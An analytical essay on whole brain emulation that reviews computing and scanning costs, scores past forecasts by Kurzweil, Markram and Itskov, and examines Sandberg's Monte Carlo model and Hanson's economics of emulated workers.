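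Estimates for a mouse vary more. The website gives 5 to 10 petaflops, while the longer report gives about 0.1. Schons thinks about 20 GPUs (graphics processors, such as the H100) could run a mouse brain made of the simplest neurons. At H100 prices, they would cost $600,000, which is within the roadmap's budget for 2023 even under the higher estimate.

Running a brain model takes far more hardware than one would estimate by counting its operations. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues ran a model of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on Japan's K computer. Zanichelli and colleagues give the machine's speed as 11.3 petaflops and report that the model ran 578 times slower than real time. Scaling that to 10^15 synapses in real time gives about 10^21 FLOPS, a thousand times the published level 4 requirement. Much of that gap probably comes from processors waiting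 for data, but a project would still have to pay for those processors.

### A human-sized model with guessed wiring

The Fudan University model, built by Lu and colleagues, shows how far computing alone can go. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 GPUs at between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons attributes the slowdown mainly to the time processors spent waiting for messages from one another.

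The processors had 16 gigabytes of memory each, about 224 terabytes in all. That is less than five bytes per synapse, while Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight. The model also has only a twentieth of the roadmap's 10^15 synapses. If the work grew in proportion to the number of synapses, simulating all 10^15 in real time would take 1,400 to 2,500 times as much effective computing power.

More hardware would not turn the model into an emulation, because nobody measured its wiring. The team inferred it from three kinds of brain scan, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. Structural MRI gave the density of neurons in cubes three millimetres across. Diffusion imaging, which follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between one cube and another. PET scans, which use radioactive tracers, gave the share of connections that leave each region, from about 13%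 in the cerebellum to 29% in the cortex. If neurons were spread evenly, each cube would hold about two million of them, and the scans don't show which of those neurons connects to which.

Lu and colleagues then adjusted the model until its activity resembled functional MRI recordings of a person judging images. The correlation between the two was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. The model's output also predicted participants' emotional ratings of the images, with a correlation of 0.655.

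These results are real, but the match does not show that the guessed wiring is right. Functional MRI averages blood flow over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different wirings could produce the same averages.

### Scanning and tracing

The roadmap's only scanning projection precise enough to score is that a microscope with 1,000 beams would record a billion voxels a second by about 2018. Manufacturers met the projection for peak speed, using fewer, faster beams, but not for sustained speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the German company Zeiss had a 61-beam microscope approaching a billion voxels a second in 2015, and that current 91-beam machines reach 3.6 billion in bursts. Averaged over round-the-clock operation, including downtime and changes of sample, the rate falls to between 100 and 200 million voxels a second.

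The time needed to scan a brain depends on the microscopes' sustained speed. The roadmap's scenario for a human brain required 35,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. They put the price of one advanced microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, so the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

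Researchers have mapped much larger pieces of tissue than they could in 2008, when the only complete connectome was the roundworm's. They have since mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed volume is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and people have fully corrected the reconstructions of only about 2% of its neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Its first release included fully corrected reconstructions of 104 cells out of about 16,000.

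Sandberg and Bostrom expected software to take over the tracing of neurons, and it largely has. People still have to correct the software's errors, a step called proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one mouse pyramidal neuron, among the hardest kinds to trace, takes about 40 hours to proofread. At $10 an hour that is $400, and a laboratory paying for the service might spend $500 to $1,000.

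The cost of reconstructing a neuron from start to finish fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome in 1986 to about $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects. If the $100 figure applies to 2024, the cost fell tenfold about every 17 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page summary of the same research, shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030. That would be a hundredfold drop in about six years, much faster than the historical trend. The comparison also mixes species, and a mouse neuron is much larger and more branched than a worm's or a young fish's.

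### Two prices for a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues, who work with Schons, cite the same study for a proofreading cost "upwards of $1 billion", so the lower end is uncertain.

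Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. He relies on three advances:

- expansion microscopy, which swells tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show synapses;
- protein barcodes, which give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels;
- AI that proofreads traced neurons.

The proofreading gain is the easiest to check. Its developers report an 84-fold increase in speed, which would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate from $7–21 billion to $83–250 million. Adding Wellcome's imaging cost gives a total of roughly $280–550 million. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", assuming that proofreading becomes almost automatic. That estimate fits the total better than $100 million does.

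Reaching $100 million also requires cheaper imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Tavakoli and colleagues expanded mouse brain tissue and imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope. At that rate, about 75 microscopes running continuously could image a whole mouse brain in five years. That number is manageable, but the brain is half a million times larger than the sample, and its tissue would have to expand evenly throughout.

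Barcoding is further from ready. Labs usually deliver the barcodes with viruses, and a recent virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. The 84-fold proofreading gain comes from high-quality electron microscope images and may not fully carry over to light microscopy. The Wellcome estimate is based on roughly the methods of 2023, while Schons's lower figure depends on several methods that have worked separately on small samples also working together on a whole brain.

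Existing plans are slower. According to Schons, a programme that America's National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033. On his five-year timeline, the connectome itself would be finished by about 2031.

### The predicted obstacles

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and funding for scanning facilities to be the most likely obstacles. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms.

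Small brains provide the best evidence for the newer view. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a roundworm has. If computing power had been the main obstacle, someone should have emulated the worm decades ago. Researchers still lack measurements of how strongly each synapse acts and how each neuron responds.

The growth rates support the same conclusion. The summary estimates that the capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Computing per dollar on commodity hardware has grown more than twice as fast.

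The summary's verdict is still a judgement by people who want more money for data collection, and the summary lists projects for donors to fund. The verdict also fits small brains better than human ones. The Fudan team's simulation ran far slower than real time even though they had to leave out most of the synapses, and Schons expects a human-scale simulation to need about 20,000 GPUs, which would cost $600 million at H100 prices. Sandberg and Bostrom were right that computing limits large simulations, but wrong to rank it as a bigger constraint than the data needed to make a simulation accurate.

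They were closer to right about their other obstacle, funding for scanning. Much of the missing data consists of wiring diagrams, which researchers could produce faster with more microscopes and proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the shortage of data is partly due to a lack of money and staff.

Scanning facilities would not record brain activity, however, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. The alternative is functional inference, which Sandberg and Bostrom did not list among the most likely obstacles.

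Researchers have made some progress on that problem. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope. They found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Their result covers one property of synapses in one region of the mouse brain.

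## Checking the record of public promises to reverse-engineer the brain

Sandberg and Bostrom laid out their reasoning, so readers can see which of their assumptions failed. The best-known promises about brain emulation had bolder dates and fewer caveats. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who works at Google, expected scientists to have reverse-engineered the brain by about now, meaning they would understand it well enough to reproduce it. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, promised an artificial human brain by 2019. Dmitry Itskov, a Russian businessman, published a schedule for moving human minds into machines by 2045.

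### Kurzweil's dates for computers and brains

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expected supercomputers to have "the requisite hardware to emulate human intelligence" by 2010, and personal computers to have it by 2020. He predicted that scientists would have "a detailed understanding of how all the regions of the human brain work" within two decades, and that "effective software models of human intelligence" would exist by the mid-2020s. He also expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person by conversing with it, by the end of the 2020s.

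He put the hardware requirement at 10^16 calculations per second, a hundredth of the roadmap's published figure for a spiking neural network. The fastest supercomputer of late 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, reached about 2.6 × 10^15. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 a year later, so his prediction for supercomputers was nearly right. His prediction for personal computers was much further off. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020 performed about 3.6 × 10^13 32-bit operations per second, so a PC would have needed about 280 of them. Counting low-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but does not close it.

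Computing did become far cheaper, though more slowly than Kurzweil had claimed. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling about every year, and that the rate was rising. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, after inflation. That works out to one doubling every sixteen months. Eighteen annual doublings would have given 262,000 times as much.

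Kurzweil estimated that reproducing what each brain region does would take 10^16 calculations per second, but that uploading a person, which requires copying their individual neurons and connections, would take 10^19. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in the early 2030s. The RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost roughly $1,000 in 2005 dollars when it came out in 2022, provides about 1/120,000 of that speed at 32-bit precision. If speed per dollar doubles every sixteen months from then, $1,000 will buy 10^19 calculations per second in about 2045.

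Kurzweil's predictions about the brain have done worse than his predictions about computing. In 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every brain region within twenty years, and nobody had one by 2025. He had argued that the resolution and bandwidth of brain scanning were doubling each year, which would multiply them a thousandfold in a decade. The 2025 summary by Zanichelli's team estimates that the capacity to collect brain data grows about fivefold a decade. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is wide enough to explain why his prediction failed. He also expected nanobots, robots small enough to travel through capillaries, to scan living brains from the inside during the 2020s, but nobody has built one.

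The target date has also tended to stay the same number of years away. In an interview in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything*, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect an accurate simulation of all brain regions by the late 2020s. In 2010, according to Wired's *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), he thought reverse-engineering might be two decades off, as he had in 2005. The wording differs each time, so he may not have thought he was moving a date.

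His uploading forecast has slipped too. In 2005 he called the end of the 2030s a conservative date. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), an article adapted from the newer book, he expects people to be able to back up their minds as the mid-2040s approach. Reading notes on the book, Live Forever Club's *The Singularity is Nearer*, give the early 2040s for nanobots that copy the data in a living brain. The article describes a gradual process in which people extend their brains with computers until the digital part is powerful enough to model the biological part. His forecast therefore depends on very advanced AI and is little evidence of when neuroscientists could emulate a brain without it.

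### The AI date survived without the brain

Kurzweil predicted that AI would come before emulation, with AI passing the Turing test by 2029 and uploading following about a decade later. But he thought the AI would come largely from studying the brain. He expected scans to yield working models of each brain region, which would supply the software of intelligence and which engineers would combine with other AI techniques. Most of this approach would count as neuromorphic AI.

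The AI forecast looks good so far. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute text conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, on a much harder version of the test, is still open.

The models behind that result don't contain reverse-engineered brain regions. Kurzweil now credits the surge in AI to neural networks with many layers, which became practical in the mid-2010s once computing was cheap enough. He describes these networks as only roughly modelled on mammalian brains. Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book*, lists what Kurzweil thought AI still lacked in 2024. The list includes common sense, a feel for social nuance, and enough memory for context, but not better brain scans.

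The brain did inspire artificial neural networks, which began as simplified neurons, but that was decades before 2005, and the scanning programme that was meant to supply the rest never produced the models. Kurzweil's success with AI is therefore evidence that cheap computing can lead to capable AI, but it shouldn't make anyone more confident in his dates for copying brains.

### Markram's ten years

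Markram launched the Blue Brain Project at EPFL in 2005, with IBM as a partner, to build a biologically detailed model of brain tissue. At first he was careful about dates. Fitzgerald (2006) reports in *Mind over matter* that Markram conceded an accurate simulation of a human brain was more than a few years away.

In July 2009, Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that building an artificial human brain was achievable within a decade. "We can do it in 10 years," he said, adding that if his team succeeded it would "send a hologram to TED to talk" (Fildes, *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*). Blue Brain, his project, then had a model of "tens of thousands" of neurons, according to the extract in Fight Aging!'s *Bold Predictions on Artificial Brains* (2009). A human brain has 86 billion, at least a million times as many, so the model would have had to double in size every six months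 for ten years while remaining accurate.

Markram held other people's claims to a high standard. That November, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, which won him a major supercomputing prize. Markram objected that the simulated neurons were far too simple. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him calling the paper a "hoax" and a "scam".

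In January 2013 the European Commission chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two winners of a two-year contest for grants of about a billion euros each. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported at the time that many neuroscientists were already in uproar over the idea and its budget. The project started that October and was to run for ten years.

In July 2014, after the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience from its core plans, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the Commission; the number later passed 800. They called the project's approach too narrow, criticised how it was run, and threatened to boycott it unless the Commission reviewed both. The leaders replied that neuroscience needed a new way to combine its scattered data, and that simulation would provide one.

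A mediation committee under the German engineer Wolfgang Marquardt largely sided with the critics in March 2015. It concluded that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, including that the project would simulate a whole human brain within its planned lifetime. A broader board replaced the three-man executive that included Markram, and the project turned to building shared research tools.

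When the Human Brain Project closed in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million, roughly half the advertised sum. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a data and software platform called EBRAINS, and two large neuromorphic computers, in Manchester and Heidelberg. Its researchers had also built personalised models of epilepsy patients' brains, which surgeons were testing in a clinical trial to help them decide where to operate. These results are useful, but none is an emulation of a human brain or close to one.

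Blue Brain continued separately until the end of 2024. In 2015 it published a model of 31,000 neurons in about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. A later model of one region of rat cortex had 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Both models were wired using statistical rules, so they were simulations rather than emulations.

Markram received less money than he was promised, and he had long defended his timeline by saying that the date depended more on money than on time. But twice the budget would hardly have closed a 20,000-fold gap in size, and no amount of spending on computers would have supplied the missing measurements.

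### A schedule with early deadlines

Itskov's 2045 Initiative, founded in 2011, set four deadlines. By 2020 people would control a humanoid robot with their thoughts. By 2025 a robot body would keep a transplanted human brain alive. By 2035 an artificial brain would receive a person's personality, and by 2045 the person would have a body like a hologram.

The first step has been partly achieved. Paralysed people had already steered robotic arms through brain implants in 2012, but nobody has a whole robot body to live through. Nobody has attempted the second step, which was due in 2025. The later deadlines haven't passed yet, but since the project missed that one, there is little reason to expect it to achieve the much harder step due in 2035.

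| Promise | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: supercomputer with 10^16 calculations a second | 2010 | K computer reached it in 2011 | Missed by a year |
| Kurzweil: the same in a personal computer | 2020 | It would have taken about 280 top gaming cards | Missed |
| Kurzweil: detailed understanding of every brain region | 2025 | Nobody has it | Missed |
| Kurzweil: effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Capable AI, but no working models of all brain regions | Depends on the reading |
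| Kurzweil: AI passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in short chats, harder version still open | Not yet due, on course |
| Kurzweil: uploading | Late 2030s | He now gives the 2040s | Not yet due, slipping |
| Markram: artificial human brain | 2019 | Detailed models of pieces of rat cortex | Missed |
| Itskov: thought-controlled robot body | 2020 | Robotic arms | Partly met |
| Itskov: transplanted brain in a robot body | 2025 | Nobody has attempted it | Missed |
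| Itskov: personality moved to an artificial brain | 2035 | No working method | Not yet due |

### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a reply to Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They wrote that reaching that scientific understanding on Kurzweil's timeline would require a "massive acceleration" in brain science.

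They expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more". On this view, steadily better instruments would not produce steady progress, because each discovery adds to what is left to explain.

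Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, which has a section answering critics who stress the brain's complexity. He also argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as its finished wiring, since the design has to fit in the genome. In the book, he estimates the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes and argues that a brain region can be simpler to model than the neurons in it because the same patterns repeat many times.

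The genome does limit how much inherited design there is to discover. But scientists can't work out what a cell will do from its genome without also understanding the chemistry that carries out the genome's instructions. The genome also leaves out everything a person has learned, which an emulation of that person would have to capture. The genome argument works better for AI, where a fairly short program can acquire most of its abilities from training data.

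Fifteen years later, each side has been partly right. Brain science has not accelerated as Kurzweil needed, but Allen and Greaves badly underrated the prospect of building AI from scratch. They thought AI programs were too brittle, and gave the example of a program that can't infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. One reader, in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, replied that they focused too heavily on copying human intelligence, and that by the time AI could make that inference, strong AI would probably be close. Language models now make that inference easily.

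### Why the promises failed

Kurzweil and Markram both based their predictions about brain emulation on computing power. In a speech at a 2013 congress that Itskov organised, Kurzweil based his forecast for 2045 on "the amount of computation you need to functionally simulate a human brain" (TheBlaze, *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil's astonishing predictions about the future of technology*, 2013). He knew that emulation also needed scans and software, but he wrongly assumed that they would improve about as fast as computers.

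Markram had a reason to make a bold promise when seeking funding. The Commission was offering a billion euros for a visionary goal, and a plan to build better databases would have been a weaker entry. He may still have believed his own date, which he had announced before winning the grant. But because the contest favoured applicants who promised a great deal, the winning promise was likely to be an overestimate even if every applicant was sincere.

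Loose wording makes it hard to establish that a prediction failed. Kurzweil's prediction of a "software model of human intelligence" failed if the phrase means a working model of the brain, but came true on time if it means a chatbot. In 2024 he wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", his name for the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence. His evidence included smartphones, game-playing programs, language models and cheap genome sequencing, but no measure of how well anyone understands the brain. He had earlier graded 147 of the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book and counted 86% as correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong graded a sample of predictions from the same book and rated only about 40% true or weakly true.

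A company could also sell a digital version of a person as an upload without scanning anyone's brain. At the 2013 congress, the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt described "mindclones", digital versions of people made from a "mindfile" of their personal data, according to the Live Science article *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives another example, "replicants", which are avatars with a dead person's manner and memories.

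### How to discount the next promise

These cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they are famous partly because they were so bold. But they suggest some checks to make before using a claim with a target date in a forecast.

- Split the claim into computing, scanning and neuroscience, and look for separate evidence on each. If only the computing has a trend behind it, treat the date as the earliest possible one.
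- Work out the growth it requires. Divide what the forecaster promises by what exists today, and compare the implied doubling time with the past rate for that particular capability. Markram's claim fails this check using only figures available in 2009.
- Write down a test that an outsider could apply, and score the claim on both its strict and its loose reading. If a chatbot would pass, the date is not evidence about emulation.
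- Look up what the same person said five or ten years earlier. If the event was twenty years away then and is twenty years away now, the number mostly means "not soon".
- When the forecaster is raising money, give weight to results already published and very little to the final date. The same goes for recent company announcements about flies and mice.
- Keep separate records for separate subjects. Someone who was right about AI or chip prices has earned trust on those, and still has to earn it on brains.

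## Estimating which capability arrives last, and whether arrival would be sudden

Whole brain emulation can arrive only when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all good enough, but Kurzweil and Markram based their predicted dates on computing alone. Which of the three comes last also affects how much warning people would get and how many emulations somebody could afford to run in the first year.

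### Three ways the wait could end

Sandberg and Bostrom think the three capabilities are unlikely to mature at the same time. If computing came last, researchers would already know how to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model, but they could only afford to run small ones. As computers got cheaper, they would emulate an insect, then a mouse, then a monkey, so everyone could see that human emulation was coming. On the roadmap's commodity price trend, a honeybee emulation becomes affordable 51 years before a human one, a mouse 19 years before, a cat about 10 and a macaque 5.4. On the supercomputer trend, the gap between macaque and human is only 3.2 years.

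Those gaps apply only if the budget stays the same. If a $1 million mouse emulation worked convincingly, a government could close the gap between mouse and human immediately by spending $1 billion on a computer. People would get the full 19 years of warning only if the mouse emulation project was already spending as much as anybody would spend on a human one.

If neuroscience comes last, fast computers and good scanners will already exist, but the models won't yet behave like brains. Progress could be sudden if somebody then works out how to set the missing parameters and the same method works on larger brains. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a small project with modest computers could then go quickly from emulating simple organisms to emulating complex ones, leaving society little time to prepare.

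Adequate scanning could arrive suddenly or gradually. A new kind of microscope could suddenly solve the problem if existing ones can't detect some feature that matters. If they can detect everything necessary but work too slowly, progress depends on how many of them somebody buys. Money also buys computing power, but Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to do less to fill gaps in neuroscience. Governments and large investors would therefore have more control over the timing if computing power or scanning speed came last.

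### What the order means for the economy

The economist Robin Hanson lists the same three requirements in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), then describes the world after the transition has settled down. His main point is that firms could train one emulated worker and run millions of copies, so factories could in effect produce workers as well as machines. He thinks the economy might then double every month or week, compared with every 15 years or so now, while human wages might fall to the cost of running a copy.

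Econlib (2008), an economics website, quotes an earlier estimate by Hanson of how quickly this could happen. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years it might grow a million-fold. Hanson gets these rates by assuming that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, as it did in the last two transitions. Two past cases are very little to extrapolate from. Also, dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months, which is longer than the week to a month he states.

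Employers would make copies on that scale only if a copy cost less than a worker, so the implications of Hanson's argument depend on which of the three capabilities arrives last. If computing came last, the first emulation might cost $1 billion, too much to replace any workers. At the commodity rate, the price would take another 19 years to fall to $1 million. If neuroscience came last, copies could be cheap from the start, and the growth Hanson describes could begin almost at once.

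If scanning came last, computing would already be cheap, but few people would have been scanned. On Hanson's account, that would hardly slow growth, because he expects employers to choose a few hundred of the most productive people anyway and make trillions of copies of them.

Hanson also accepts that emulations could become useful abruptly even if the technology improves steadily. In an exchange in Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that there is a sharp threshold in how well an emulation runs as the technology improves, and Hanson replies, "Exactly." This is plausible for paid work. An emulation that becomes confused after an hour is worth little to an employer, but a slightly better one might do a full day's work. Crossing the threshold would shock the economy only if copies were already cheap by then.

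Hanson told The World Transformed that people should diversify what they own, in case wages fall suddenly while the returns to capital and real estate rise. This advice is most urgent if neuroscience is the last capability to arrive, since people would then have the least time to act on it.

### Sandberg's random scenarios

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put probabilities on the three cases. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random, then counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios, each with these draws:

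- **Level of detail:** a bell curve centred on electrophysiology, around level 5 of the roadmap's scale, with a spread of one level. This sets how much computing the emulation needs.
- **Computing budget:** between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely.
- **Hardware curve:** an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially and then flattens, fitted to a random resample of historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006.
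- **Research start:** some point in the 30 years after 2014 when scientists move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains.
- **Scanning time:** a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, counted from the research start. Any negative draw becomes positive.
- **Neuroscience time:** a much broader distribution, with a standard deviation of 30 years, counted from the same start.

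Emulation arrives when the last of the three capabilities does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Sandberg based the scanning time on large engineering projects such as the sequencing of the human genome, but he had no such comparison for neuroscience. Scientists can't tell which past problems resemble an open-ended one until they have nearly solved it, which is too late for the comparison to help with forecasting.

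Here is one scenario worked by hand. Suppose the draws are level 5, a budget of $100 million, a research start in 2025, 14 years for scanning and 35 for neuroscience. A level 5 model needs 10^22 FLOPS, so each dollar has to buy 10^14 FLOPS, or 10^8 MFLOPS. The roadmap's commodity formula can stand in for the random hardware curve:

T_hardware = 2007 + 6.36 × log10(10^8/2.33) = 2055

T_scanning = 2025 + 14 = 2039

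T_neuroscience = 2025 + 35 = 2060

Emulation arrives in 2060, when neuroscience, the last capability it needs, is ready. Computing has kept getting cheaper since 2055, so the computer for one emulation costs about $20 million and the budget would pay for five.

If the level of detail were 4 instead of 5, emulation would still arrive in 2060, but each emulation would run on a computer costing about $2,000. If the level stayed at 5 and neuroscience took 20 years, hardware would arrive last, and the budget would pay for exactly one emulation in 2055.

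### What the model gives

Sandberg's main results use the Koh and Magee data. He also ran the model with older data from Nordhaus, and with an exponential curve that never flattens.

| Result | Koh and Magee, S-curve | Nordhaus, S-curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Close to zero |
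| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | None |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Most |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Few |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Few |

The medians count only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. With the Koh and Magee data, emulation never arrives in 20% of scenarios, so the chance of it arriving by 2064 is 40%, and the median across all scenarios falls in the early 2070s. With the Nordhaus data, slightly more than half the scenarios fail, so there is no median across all scenarios. Both versions also assume that scan interpretation can be solved, and the probabilities are lower if that is in doubt.

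The shares for each bottleneck also leave out the failed scenarios. This must be true of the Nordhaus version, because hardware comes last in only 32% of scenarios but prevents 51% from succeeding. Counting every failure as a hardware limit raises hardware's share to about 65% with the Koh and Magee data and 67% with the Nordhaus data, while neuroscience's share is 28% and 25%. The results for the main obstacle are therefore much more similar across the two data sets than the published shares suggest. The remaining difference is mostly in whether hardware ever becomes powerful enough.

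The shape of the hardware curve matters more than the choice of data. An S-curve assumes that the price of computing eventually reaches a floor, and Sandberg concedes that this isn't obviously true. Using an exponential instead delays the median date for emulation by 51 years, even though it lets prices keep falling, because it follows the slower long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000.

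That version now looks too pessimistic for a level 5 model. The midpoint of Sandberg's budget range, on a logarithmic scale, is about $32 million. At the commodity rate, which real prices have roughly matched since 2008, that budget would buy enough computing for level 5 in about 2058.

There may also be a mistake in the units. Sandberg describes 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second) as roughly what a level 7 model needs. The roadmap gives 10^26 FLOPS for that level, which is about 10^20 MIPS if an instruction counts as one operation. Perhaps only the label is wrong, but if Sandberg's model compared a requirement in single operations with a supply in millions, every scenario required a million times too much computing. At the commodity rate, that would make the hardware dates 38 years too late and greatly exaggerate how often hardware comes last.

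Sandberg tells readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. Running 100,000 scenarios makes the results precise but doesn't improve the guesses. The model is most useful for seeing how changing an input affects the results.

The assumed range for the start of research, 2014 to 2044, already needs replacing because 12 of those 30 years have passed. If nobody has yet begun an industrial effort to scan whole human brains, the average start moves from 2029 to 2035, and the scanning and neuroscience dates also become six years later. Someone who counts the American mouse connectome programme as the start would keep the earlier dates.

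### How many emulations on the first day

Sandberg defines "overshoot" as the number of emulations that $1 million could run when emulation first becomes possible. He chose $1 million because he thinks emulations would begin to compete with human workers at roughly that price each. In the worked scenario, the overshoot is 0.05 at level 5 and about 500 at level 4.

If hardware comes last, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the first emulation uses the whole budget of between $1 million and $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the overshoot has no such ceiling. The most tightly clustered half of Sandberg's scenarios have overshoots below 1,000, but the top quarter start at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16. A project could also use the spare computing power to run fewer emulations much faster, if the work could be divided among enough processors.

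Sandberg questions how seriously to take the largest figures, which come from scenarios where the brain proves unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough arrives late. These figures also depend on very cheap computing. His median hardware curve reaches 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS per dollar in 2100, about 800,000 times what the commodity formula gives for that year.

Energy is another reason to doubt them. Sandberg projects energy efficiency separately from hardware prices and leaves the cost of electricity out of the budget. Some of his emulations would use more electricity than the world generated in 2010. After 2050, many of his efficiency curves approach or pass the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Passing that limit would require computers that avoid erasing information.

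Smaller overshoots don't depend on any of this. The figure of 500 in the worked scenario requires only the ordinary commodity trend and a brain that can be emulated at level 4. An overshoot of that size would already make emulations much cheaper than people.

### Where the bottleneck is now

Whether computing comes last depends heavily on the level of detail. A $1 billion project can already afford the processing for level 4, but not for level 5 or 6. Real simulations waste much of a computer's speed. For mammal-sized models, Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the links between processors bigger hardware limits than raw processing. A thousandfold loss of efficiency would set a project back 19 years. Even with that delay, a level 4 emulation would probably have to wait for neuroscience or scanning. At level 6, computing could easily be last, and Sandberg and Bostrom's long series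 of animal emulations becomes more likely.

If data is the main barrier, as Zanichelli and colleagues conclude, whether emulation would arrive suddenly depends on which kind of data comes last. Progress on wiring diagrams would be gradual and fairly easy to track.

The numbers that describe how neurons and synapses behave are harder to get, because recording more activity may not be enough to determine them. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that very different values can often reproduce the same recording. To tell these values apart, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see how the rest respond. They can't do that throughout a human brain, so they would have to rely on functional inference instead. A breakthrough in functional inference could come suddenly and might work on many brains at once.

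The Carboncopies Foundation, an American non-profit that promotes brain emulation, thinks the bottleneck has moved to building working models from the data and showing that they are right (*Carboncopies Connect*, December 2025). Nobody has a validated model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The newsletter also reports a talk by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording, who argued that inferring function from data is hard in principle, especially at scale, and may require molecular measurements.

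The Foundation and Zanichelli and colleagues disagree less than it seems. The Foundation is impressed by how much structural data now exists, while Zanichelli and colleagues are concerned about the functional and molecular data missing from it. Both think researchers can't yet turn a wiring diagram into a reliable model. They differ more on the remedy, since the Foundation puts more weight on common tests and Zanichelli and colleagues on new measurements.

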